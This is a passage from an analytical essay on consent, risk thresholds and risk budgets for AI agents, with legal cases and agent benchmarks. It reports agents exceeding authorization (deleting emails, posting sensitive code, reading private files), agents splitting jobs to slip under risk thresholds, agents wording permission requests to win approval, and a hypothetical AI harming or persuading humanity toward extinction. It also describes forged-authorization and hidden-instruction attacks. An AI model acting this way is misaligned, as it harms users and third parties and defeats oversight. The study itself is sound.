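Compensation is a principled answer, but it fails in some of the cases it was needed for. Sobel describes someone like the late Howard Hughes, very rich and very fussy about contaminants, who will accept no sum for breathing slightly dirtier air, so nobody may pollute it. An official could set the price instead, but then somebody else decides what the air is worth to him. And if the pollutant kills someone in the prime of life, no payment makes up for it. Sobel quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's remark that "when the going gets tough, rights theorists tend to turn utilitarian." Nozick, for example, decides which pollution to permit by asking whether its benefits exceed its costs, though he also requires the people who benefit to pay.

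### Leaving people room to act

Another repair is to deny that tiny effects violate rights. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who defend self-ownership, had conceded that on a strict reading you violate my rights if putting out a dangerous fire sends a chip of stone flying that lightly flicks my hand a hundred yards away. Badhwar (2018), in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, replies that this reading is self-defeating. Self-ownership is supposed to give each person the fullest rights that everyone else can have too, but if nobody can move without violating somebody's rights, then nobody has a right to move and the rights protect no freedom.

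Badhwar draws on the philosopher Eric Mack's essay *Elbow Room for Rights* (2015). Mack argues that a sensible account of rights will not treat minor intrusions as boundary crossings if people need to make them to exercise their own rights. He cites the 1862 English case *Bamford v. Turnley*, in which the court regarded burning leaves and emptying cesspools as part of the common and necessary use of houses. Someone who makes the same smoke out of malice does wrong, because the malice shows disregard for the neighbour.

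Mack's repair seems the most principled, because its exception follows from the purpose of rights and does not require adding up gains and losses across people. But it is vague. Bryan (2020) reports in *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership* that Sobel worries a right to live one's life in one's own way needs more working out before it can do what Mack wants. Badhwar grants that new technology can change what counts as a mere annoyance, and robots may do so. The user's need for elbow room also does not obviously extend to a machine that works through the night.

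Badhwar adds that a person violates a right only if the harm was intended, foreseeable or the result of negligence. If a sudden storm capsizes a ship despite the crew's best efforts, the crew are not murderers. This may excuse a freak accident, but Sobel points out that it doesn't excuse small risks that the person acting knows about. A manufacturer that has tested its robot, for example, knows roughly how often the robot drops things.

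### Ten thousand small risks

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging something it may not touch. A designer who tolerates no risk has to forbid all of them. D'Alessandro similarly argues about AI in general that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such risks leaves an AI unable to act.

The obvious remedy is a threshold. If the designer forbids only actions with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage, the agent may take all 10,000. But if the accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one that day is

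$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The agent damages something about once a day on average, though no single action breaks the rule. If the accidents share a cause, such as a software fault, they may cluster on a few days, but the average stays the same.

Whether a risk falls under the threshold also depends on what counts as one action. A job with a 10 percent chance of damage is far over the threshold. If the job is divided into 200 steps, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of damage, every step passes, although the total risk is still about 9.5 percent. An agent that earns reward for finishing jobs has an incentive to divide them up.

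Spreading a risk over many people has the same effect. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses an example from the philosopher David McCarthy in which someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. The pond exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. The river exposes a million people to a risk of one in a million each, so the chance of harming at least one of them is again about 63 percent. A threshold for individual risk set between 1 in 1,000 and one in a million would rule out the pond but allow the river.

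Smith also shows that some acts are wrong however small the risk. Making toast carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and nobody objects. Now suppose there are 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and only one holds a bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, aims it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The risk of firing the bullet is 1 in 600,000. A rule that permits any risk below 1 in 500,000 would allow this, yet the neighbour plainly has a complaint.

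McCarthy answers that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that rights carry very little weight if a wish for toast can outweigh one. McCarthy also distinguishes Russian roulette from making toast by intention, since imposing a risk is the point of the first but not of the second. Smith replies with a case in which the toaster is broken and someone offers the player a slice of toast in return for pulling the trigger. The player wants only the toast, yet the act is hardly better.

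Smith proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster that starts a fatal fire has malfunctioned, while a loaded revolver can kill when working as it should. A designer might similarly treat two robots differently if one drops vases only when a part fails and the other's usual route brushes past them.

Sobel adds further objections to thresholds. Under a threshold, a government would infringe no one's rights by holding a lottery that gave each citizen a tiny chance of losing their organs. Someone could also impose a risk just under the limit for no benefit. And a tiny difference in probability can completely change the verdict, as with the robot that discards wallets it is less than 80 percent sure somebody owns.

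Sobel recommends that defenders of self-ownership let the seriousness of an infringement vary with the size of the risk and the harm. An action that causes $N$ of the relevant harm might have to produce at least $20N$ of social good. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a \$60 vase, the expected loss is 0.6 cents, so it may act if the action is worth at least 12 cents. Over 10,000 such actions, it would break one vase on average and do at least \$1,200 worth of work. This is the Hand formula with extra weight on the owner's loss, and Sobel concedes that no single multiplier will match all our intuitions.

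The proposal handles toast and pollution well, but it openly uses cost-benefit reasoning. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reports an objection to this kind of reasoning from a writer named Mulkeen, who thinks it makes rights less important than social utility, the reverse of what defenders of rights want. Bryan argues more specifically that if good consequences justify interfering with people, they should justify it equally when the benefit goes to the person interfered with. A robot could then override its neighbours for their own good, provided the benefit was 20 times the cost. Bryan prefers to start from the duties people already owe one another, allowing interference with someone only where that person has a duty to help.

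### Risk budgets

A designer can also limit the total risk over a period. If $p_i$ is the chance that action $i$ causes damage and $B$ is the budget, the rule is

$$\sum_i p_i \le B$$

The chance of any damage during the period is then at most $B$, whether or not the accidents are independent. Dividing a job into steps no longer helps the agent, because the steps use up the same budget.

With a budget of 1 percent a day, the agent in the example may take 100 of its 10,000 actions, and the chance of at least one accident in a year is still about 97 percent. If the 1 percent has to last all year, an agent working around the clock at its usual pace uses it up in the first fifteen minutes. To stay within that budget while taking all 10,000 actions every day, it would have to reduce the risk of each to about 1 in 365 million. Budgets therefore make sense only if they differ by type of harm, since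 most people would accept a higher chance of a chipped cup than of a broken wrist.

The designer must also decide whether the budget limits the risk each person may impose or the risk each person may have to bear, a distinction Sobel draws. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots pass the neighbour's porch, and each imposes a 1 in 1,000 risk of damage over the year. Every robot keeps within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the neighbour's chance of suffering some damage is about 63 percent. A limit on the risk the neighbour bears would prevent this, but the robots would have to share records, and each robot's permission to use the porch would depend on what the others had already done.

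An agent with a risk budget still needs cost-benefit reasoning to decide how to spend it. If all its actions are equally risky, it will take the 100 most valuable. When the least valuable of these is worth 2 cents, the agent is behaving as though each expected accident cost $0.02 / 0.0001 = 200$ dollars, much as it would under an impact penalty of that size. But more valuable work leads to more accidents under a penalty, while a budget keeps the total risk fixed. Overman and Bayati's system combines the two by adjusting its penalty to keep the long-run rate of harm near a target.

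Budgets might also make consent practical. A neighbour can't answer 10,000 questions a day but could agree to one budget for the year. Nozick discussed a similar suggestion by Charles Fried, that people might let others impose trivial risks on them in exchange for permission to do the same. As Sobel reports, Railton objected that people impose very unequal risks on one another. A neighbour who owns no robot would bear the risk from the user's robot and get nothing in return, so the user might have to offer something else, such as a promise to pay for breakages.

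### The same risks under an impact penalty

Impact measures avoid paralysis by giving tiny effects tiny penalties. In the earlier two-vase example, relative reachability gave a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the first vase. A 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it adds an expected penalty of 0.00005 per action. If delivering a box takes 100 actions and earns a reward of 1, the expected penalty is 0.005 and the robot delivers the box. The penalties add up across actions, so the robot gains nothing by dividing a job into smaller steps, and it has no reason to take risks that earn no reward.

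The designer can make the robot more careful by raising the weight $\beta$, but the same weight applies to every change. The robot would refuse to deliver the box only if $\beta$ were above 200. At that weight, the penalty for smashing the user's unwanted vase would be 100, so the robot would also refuse to smash it for a reward of 1. A consent rule can treat permitted and accidental breakage separately. The penalty is the same for the revolver and the toaster if they are equally likely to cause the same change, so a large enough reward would lead the robot to pull the trigger.

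### The paralysis argument

All these calculations assume that someone can estimate the risk. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) considers effects that nobody can foresee. Driving to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and since a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, a different child may be born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act which alters 700,000 days of people's lives, however slightly, has probably changed a conception. A single trip may alter fewer days than that, but its effects continue. If it changes a conception, the new person will delay other people, cause some accidents and prevent others. Over the centuries, the trip may cause and prevent hundreds or thousands of deaths.

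The argument also relies on two common beliefs: that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Suppose that the trip will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100, and that each death caused counts as $-2$ and each death prevented as $+1$. The trip then scores $-200 + 100 = -100$. If the driver stays at home, just as many people may die or survive, but the driver has only allowed it to happen. Each death then counts as $-1$ and each survival as $+1$, for a total of 0. A carton of milk doesn't make up for the difference, so the driver should stay at home and, by the same reasoning, do as little as possible there.

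MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling enchanted dice for \$1, when the roll is about as likely to kill someone as to save someone. Most people who accept the two beliefs would refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen regard total inaction as an absurd conclusion and present the argument as a problem for those beliefs. They think the best way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future, so that some actions do enough expected good to outweigh the harm.

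Two replies are less demanding. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that merely influencing a chain of events is not the kind of causing that matters in ethics. Your mother's schoolteacher did not cause your birth, even if you would not exist had the lessons ended a minute later. D'Alessandro favours the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's answer that if an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip for milk is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so the reason against doing harm gets no extra weight.

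Unruh's reply seems right about remote effects. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related defence, which appeals to everyone's prospects before the act, but without some limit of this kind a designer couldn't let an agent do anything. Unruh's reply doesn't excuse the agent that takes 10,000 actions, because each action raises a particular owner's risk.

Impact measures are similarly biased towards inaction, since they compare each action with doing nothing. If an agent could predict every way its actions would change who is conceived, and had to treat each change as a deviation, it too would do nothing. In practice, its model leaves out most of the world, and discounting reduces the weight of effects far in the future.

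### Would a harm-avoiding machine be safe?

D'Alessandro argues that a duty-bound AI need not be safe, because its duties could lead to worse outcomes than paralysis, where the agent does nothing. Everyone who is born will suffer some harm. If harms count for much more than benefits, creating a person is hard to justify, and an AI could conclude that people should stop having children. A duty based on consent can lead to the same conclusion, because nobody can agree before being born to the serious harms that life will bring.

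An AI might respond by refusing to help. But some philosophers hold that a person should commit a smaller violation now to avoid committing larger ones later. By that reasoning, an AI that expects people to use it to create $10^{23}$ or more new people might disable the roughly $10^{10}$ people alive today to avoid helping. If its duties rule out harming anyone in the process, it could still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

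A strict side constraint on each present action blocks the attack on humanity, though not the persuasion. Designers could also add absolute safety rules, but D'Alessandro notes that these raise the problem of thresholds again. If every available act is over the limit, a bare threshold gives the AI no reason to prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing human extinction. He cites requirements for a better theory, but no theory that meets them is widely accepted yet. Such a theory would allow benefits to justify very small risks but not large ones, and would rank less serious violations above more serious ones when every option is bad.

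These scenarios depend on an AI that follows its principles even to conclusions that would make most people doubt them. D'Alessandro answers that we can't rely on a machine to have the common sense and fear of social disapproval that hold people back. He is less worried about duties based on self-ownership, because bringing a child into the world doesn't obviously use the child in a forbidden way. But he thinks these duties raise their own safety problems, as in the case of a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in a garage. The hobbyist owns the garage and crosses nobody's boundary until the virus escapes, so a consent rule can forbid the work only if it also limits the risks people may impose on others.

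## Whose consent counts, and whether agents keep within it

A neighbour's consent to a risk budget is meaningful only if the neighbour was the right person to ask, understood the request and can rely on the robot to stop at the agreed limit. These conditions are more likely to fail with agents, because an agent usually takes instructions from one user while its actions affect many other people.

### A user's permission and a platform's refusal

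A user can waive their own claims but not a neighbour's. This rule is easy to apply to the two vases, since each has a single owner, but harder to apply to an online shopping account. The account contains the customer's orders, addresses and payment details, but the shop owns the computers that store them. If the customer wants an agent to use the account and the shop objects, it isn't obvious which of them the agent should follow.

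Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over such a case since 2025. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release, and Perplexity again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking an earlier agreement to keep its agents out until the two companies had settled terms. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported.

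Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least \$5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 the trial judge found that Perplexity had probably done this, because it entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that an agent's access may be unlawful even if the user has agreed to it.

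An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports the same conclusion. Power Ventures gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and it kept causing messages about a promotion to go out through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held the company liable even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

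But on August 4, 2026, the same court lifted the order against Perplexity. Judge Smith held that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, without deciding whose permission counts. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and he treated the Assistant as the customer's tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to criminal charges for helping the Assistant get in.

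The ruling covers only these two laws and the facts then before the court. It leaves tort claims open, and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

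Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. In a pop-up, it now tells Muse's users that unauthorized agents violate its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

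Both sides agree that Amazon owns the computers, but they disagree about whether a customer's agent counts as a separate visitor. If it does, a strict consent rule seems to settle the dispute as soon as Amazon refuses, because customers can't waive Amazon's claims over its computers. On Smith's description, nobody new has entered, because the customer was already welcome and has started using a better tool. Ownership therefore doesn't help a designer choose between these descriptions.

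If Amazon instead sued in tort for trespass to its computers, it would probably have to show that the Assistant had impaired them, under the rule that defeated Intel's claim against Hamidi. Smith found Amazon's evidence of threatened harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but he considered this too abstract. Amazon's expert had only one example of a security risk on a shopping site, and it came from a different company's site.

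Amazon's refusal may deserve less weight than a neighbour's. Amazon invites the public in and has launched its own AI agents, so a refusal may protect it from competition more than from intrusion. Smith thought keeping the Assistant out would reduce consumers' choice. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and says they should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

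The demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than the veto. Perplexity had chosen not to send a signal that would have identified the Assistant as an AI agent and let Amazon block it, and Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself either. Owners who can't tell that an agent is present can't refuse it, so their silence isn't evidence of consent. A designer could require agents to identify themselves and leave vetoes to contracts and courts. This would put honest agents at a disadvantage, because a site that recognizes them can block them.

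### A definition of harm that leaves out strangers

Amazon at least had lawyers to press its objection. Some definitions of harm give third parties no place at all. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests have concentrated on agents that help criminals hurt other people, and have neglected agents that hurt whoever deploys them. The "owner" in their title need not own the thing that the agent damages. It is the party that deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and bears responsibility for what it does. A series of actions causes owner-harm to the owner $O$ if

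$$U_O(s') < U_O(s_0)$$

and at least one of those actions was a cause of the change. Here $s_0$ is the state of the world before the agent acts, $s'$ is the state afterwards, and $U_O$ measures how good each state is for $O$.

If the user orders the robot to smash the neighbour's vase and nobody ever finds out, the user is no worse off, so under the formula there is no harm. The neighbour's loss matters only if it leaves the user worse off, for example through a lawsuit or a lost friendship. Zhang and Jiang offer the definition to fill a gap alongside the existing tests, and it suits that purpose. But a designer who used it as the only standard would be building something close to the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

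The formula also leaves out the deployer's own consent. Suppose an agent earns its deployer \$100 and, without asking, wastes \$60 of it. The deployer is still \$40 better off than at the start, so there is no harm under the formula. Yet one of the eight categories of owner-harm is "unauthorized autonomy", in which an agent takes a consequential action without the confirmation it needed. Such an action counts as harm under the formula only if it turns out badly or if the deployer values being asked.

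It is even unclear who the Assistant's owner would be. The customer gives it access to the account, Perplexity supplies it and runs the servers that guide it, and the two companies' lawsuit is partly about who is responsible for what it does.

The experiments in *Owner-Harm* support one argument for recording ownership. Forwarding an email to a particular address is harmless if the deployer trusts the recipient and damaging if not, so a filter that checks only the content of an action will miss some harm. Zhang and Jiang found that one safety system blocked all 176 harmful requests in a test about crime but, in a second test, only 4 of 27 attacks that used hidden instructions to turn an agent against its user.

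Much of that gap came from hand-written rules that did not work on new tools. A general language model used as a filter did about equally well on both tests, but caught only 62.7 and 59.3 percent of attacks. Zhang and Jiang conclude that a defence needs to represent who owns which resources, whom the deployer trusts and what the deployer has authorized, even when it protects only the deployer.

### When every owner must agree

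A rule that requires strangers' consent may require it from a great many people. Suppose a robot has to lay a cable across ten people's gardens. The cable is worth \$20,000 to the user, and the work would do \$500 of damage to each garden, or \$5,000 in all, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But each owner can stop the whole project, and can therefore ask for much more than \$500. If two owners insist on \$10,000 each and the other eight want \$500 each, the total price is \$24,000, which is more than the cable is worth to the user. Economists call an owner who refuses a fair price in order to capture more of the gain a hold-out.

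A project that needs every owner's consent can fail even if nobody bargains hard. If each owner independently agrees with probability 0.95, the chance that all $n$ agree is $0.95^n$. That is about 60 percent for ten owners, 36 percent for twenty and less than 1 percent for a hundred. An agent could ask a hundred people in seconds, but this would not reduce their incentive to hold out.

The usual remedy is a liability rule, like the one that let the cement plant near Albany keep running if it paid its neighbours. Without that rule, any one neighbour could have demanded a share of the plant's \$45 million value in return for dropping the case. A majority vote also works for groups whose members have agreed in advance to accept the result, such as the owners in a block of flats.

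Both remedies also override people who aren't bargaining. Harvey and Lois Jacque would not name a price for crossing their field, and an outsider can't easily tell a refusal like theirs from a bargaining tactic. If the robot imagined what reasonable owners would accept, as people seem to do in the cases about Hank, it would have to make that judgement itself. Its user gains whenever it decides a refusal is a tactic, so it is safer for the robot to treat every refusal as real unless a court or a vote has overridden it.

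One owner can block the whole task only if the agent needs every owner's permission. An agent that compares prices at ten stores can still use nine if one refuses, so Amazon's refusal keeps Perplexity out of a very large store but not the others. Singh's ideal, that everyone an action adversely affects should consent to it, would give many more people a veto. A friend who dislikes a group photograph could keep it off the internet, which seems fair. It is less clear that one gardener should be able to stop the cable, especially if the damage would be slight and the user would pay for it.

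### Permission that means little

Even the right person's consent may be worth very little if they don't know what they are agreeing to. Someone who asks the Assistant to buy socks may have no idea that it sends pictures of their account pages to another company. Amazon's position has a similar weakness, because it relies on customers having agreed to its Conditions of Use with the kind of click that Singh does not regard as real consent. A court may enforce both agreements, but neither is good evidence that the customer thought about AI agents.

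Agents also complicate consent because they often write the question that the user answers. A robot clearing a hall table could ask "May I tidy the table?" or "May I throw out the blue vase?" and throw out the vase in either case. Suppose that 90 percent of users would approve the first wording and 60 percent the second. If training rewards the robot for finished tasks, it will learn to use the first wording, even though nobody intended to deceive users. At least 30 users in 100 will then have approved something they would have refused if the robot had described it plainly.

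Designers can reduce this influence by having software outside the model, rather than the agent, word the question. The software could generate it from the action, for example by naming the files that a command would delete. The user would still need to understand the description, and the agent could still choose when to ask. The agent could also keep asking until the user gave in, unless its training penalized repeated requests.

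Outsiders can forge permission too. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that mislead an agent about what its user has authorized. For instance, a document might contain a false note that the user has approved a payment. Baxter, the robot that accepted an unsupported claim of ownership, would have been easy to mislead in this way.

Users may also approve requests out of habit. Zhang and colleagues say "confirmation fatigue", in which people who face too many requests stop considering them, could affect real users, though it did not affect the simulated user in their tests. Some developers are trying to make their agents ask less often. Anthropic, for example, calls the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, "a safer way to skip permissions".

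Habitual approval is hard to detect from an approval rate alone. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a careful user approves 99 percent of the total, and a user who never reads them approves 100 percent. The two users differ only on the ten bad requests, which the careful user refuses. A developer could test for habitual approval by occasionally inserting a harmless mock request that anyone paying attention would refuse.

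Habit also affects when an agent should ask. The earlier calculation counted only the time and annoyance of a single question, but each trivial question may also make the user a little less likely to read the next one. If a robot asks about every napkin, its user may have stopped reading by the time it asks about a wallet, and the wallet's owner would bear any resulting harm.

### Testing whether agents stay within their instructions

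Even informed, careful permission has a limited scope. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure whether agents stay within it. In their introductory example, a user named Emily asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. Emily had asked only for suggestions, so the agent exceeded her permission, even though the deleted emails were promotions and she lost nothing of value.

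Each task in the benchmark has an instruction, criteria for completion, and a list of actions that go beyond the task. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues score the task as completed and record that the agent exceeded its authorization.

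The 286 test tasks come from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, expanded by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The test software does not block the forbidden actions, since being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Every task has an authorized way to finish, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort, using three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. It also varied with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9 percent with Anthropic's.

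Agents overstepped in 19.1 percent of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate. The table gives four comparisons, the first two from matched pairs of tasks.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping would do direct harm / would not | 17.9% | 20.8% | No |
| Malicious instruction / ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% | Yes |
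| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | No |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% | 21.6% | Yes |

The result on harm bears most directly on the choice between standards, because agents that had learned only to avoid damage should have overstepped much more often when no damage would follow. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a significant difference in that direction, at 24.4 percent without harm and 17.9 percent with it. The overall gap could be due to chance, though there may be a modest real difference. Over the whole benchmark, 36.6 percent of oversteps occurred in tasks where they did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test for such harm alone would have missed them.

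Agents also resisted malicious instructions better than ordinary pressures, which can come from a message, a stored memory or a file in the workspace. Defences against attackers therefore address only part of the problem. For example, when asked to find a quarterly target in its own workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file there, although no attacker had suggested it.

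Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40 percent lower in those runs, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This association does not show that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. A clearly marked boundary might prompt an agent both to ask and to hold back, even if asking itself had little effect. An experiment that required randomly chosen agents to ask would test whether asking reduces overstepping.

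The simulated user was also close to ideal, since it refused every proposal outside its authorization, was always available and never tired. A real user who clicks "yes" out of habit would approve some of those proposals. The agent would then have recorded permission for actions the user had never considered.

Zhang and colleagues infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. Their data don't support this inference, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and the rate in everyday use could be much lower. However, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions on its lists and uses fairly short tasks, so it misses other kinds of overstepping and any that develop over days of work.

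### Tempting shortcuts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a more specific failure, in which an agent widens its own authority one useful step at a time. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record already supplied is enough to write it. But the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

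They describe the agent's authority as a boundary $B$ with four parts: the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and the time for which it may keep acting. If the agent takes actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, it has drifted when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(a_i, B) > 0$$

where $\varphi(a_i, B)$ is 1 if an action violates the boundary and 0 if it doesn't. An outsider's instructions must not have caused the violation. One glance at a record therefore counts the same as a search of the whole mailbox, much as a strict consent rule treats a pin and a car alike.

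The Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 samples. In each, the agent can finish the task in a permitted way that takes some effort, or use a tempting shortcut that is not permitted. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, and the table shows five of them.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
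| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most capable models tested drifted in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also finished almost no tasks, so its low rate is weak evidence of restraint. Ministral-3-14B completed the most tasks without drifting, although it completed fewer tasks overall than Claude or the Qwen models.

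Capability alone does not explain drift. The two Qwen models in the table perform the tasks almost equally well, yet the much larger one drifts less. Across the 13 models, those that attempt more also have more chances to overstep. Making an agent plan before acting lowered the drift rate, but clean completions fell sharply too.

Agents mostly drifted by collecting too much data, usually early in a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 54 percent of samples, while each of the other three kinds of drift occurred on about a fifth or less. Least privilege would be a suitable safeguard against this, provided somebody set the agent's access for each task.

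Cao and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and do not claim to estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. High rates are likely because of how they selected samples. They ran two models on each candidate sample four times each, and kept the sample only if at least two of the eight runs included an unauthorized step.

For 86 percent of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of the eight models tested finished the work without drifting. This makes it hard to blame most of the drift on tasks that couldn't be done without it, though it doesn't show that any single model could have completed all of these tasks without drifting.

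A human audit of 20 random samples was less reassuring, with reviewers judging the compliant path feasible in only 14 (70 percent). With so few samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85 percent. The two figures may also measure different things, since an agent might find a compliant route that the designers had not planned, and a language model judged whether each run had succeeded. The audit also found valid success criteria in only 70 percent of the samples. Some of the recorded drift may therefore come from tasks that left the agent no workable alternative.

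### Whose boundary the tests enforce

AuthorizationBench bases its boundary on documented cases in which an outside source treated an action as unauthorized. Cao and colleagues based their benchmark's boundary on a workplace's policies and unwritten professional norms. Neither study asked a sample of users whether they would have minded the actions. An agent that reads one extra customer record might break an office norm and still stay within what its user meant to allow. The experiments can't settle whether intention or convention determines the scope of consent, the question raised by the example of the guest in the summer home.

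A plain-language instruction is a weak safeguard by itself. Even with a permitted route available and no attacker, capable agents often took more than they had permission to take. This is a reason to enforce limits outside the agent, but not to reject consent as a standard, because frequent violations of a standard don't make those violations permissible.

The failure rates also cannot show that consent is a better standard than harm. Emily's agent overstepped without harming her, and the researchers count that as a failure because they had already decided that authorization matters regardless of the outcome. Someone who cares only about harm could accept every figure and still regard her complaint as minor. Evidence on whether users lose trust, check their agents more often or stop delegating after a harmless overstep would help to decide how seriously to take such complaints.

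The benchmarks mainly test whether agents stay within the user's instructions, so they also provide little evidence of whether agents respect other people's consent. The agent that searched the manager's mailbox needed the manager's consent too, and an ordinary employee could not have given it. AuthorizationBench would score a robot that smashed the neighbour's vase on its user's orders as having stayed within its instructions.

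## Unowned things and shared resources

An agent that oversteps its permission could usually have asked someone first, but a robot boat fishing on the high seas has no one to ask. No country owns those waters, nobody owns a wild fish until someone catches it, and the people who will want fish in a hundred years can't consent yet.

A rule based on consent then depends entirely on its default for things nobody owns. The boat could never fish if it were allowed to take only what an owner has released, but it could empty the sea if it were allowed to take anything unowned. Zhang and colleagues' planner would ask the boat's user, who has no more authority over the sea than anyone else. Tan and colleagues' ownership robot would find no owner and start fishing.

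Courts have mostly chosen the permissive default. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a man was hunting a fox across open land in New York when another man killed it and carried it off. The court held that chasing the fox did not make it the hunter's property, and that it belonged to whoever caught it. This "rule of capture" is easy to apply, but it rewards speed. In a fishery, for example, the next boat can take any fish that one boat leaves in the water.

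Many things without a private owner are still under somebody's control. Coastal countries regulate fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, American states license hunting, and a village may open its pasture only to residents. An agent can get permission to use these resources, but from a ministry, an agency or a council rather than from each person who shares them. Designers should distinguish these jointly governed things from things that nobody governs. The robot in Tan and colleagues' simulation was free to throw away blocks that nobody owned, but hunting a wild deer without a licence is usually a crime, even though nobody owns the deer.

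People who don't exist yet can't be asked for consent. A designer could imagine what they would agree to, but that is hypothetical consent. It is also hard to show that anyone has harmed them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a long-lasting policy changes which people are born. If fishing boats empty a sea this century, most of the people living beside it in two hundred years would never have been born under a more careful policy, so they can't say that policy would have left them better off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An impact measure avoids it because it compares two states of the sea and doesn't have to identify a victim.

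### Leaving enough for others

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people may take some things held in common without everyone's consent. He wrote that if someone gathering acorns in a wood that belongs to nobody in particular had needed everyone's agreement before eating, they would have starved despite the plenty around them. He held that gathering the acorns makes them the gatherer's own, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition Locke's proviso.

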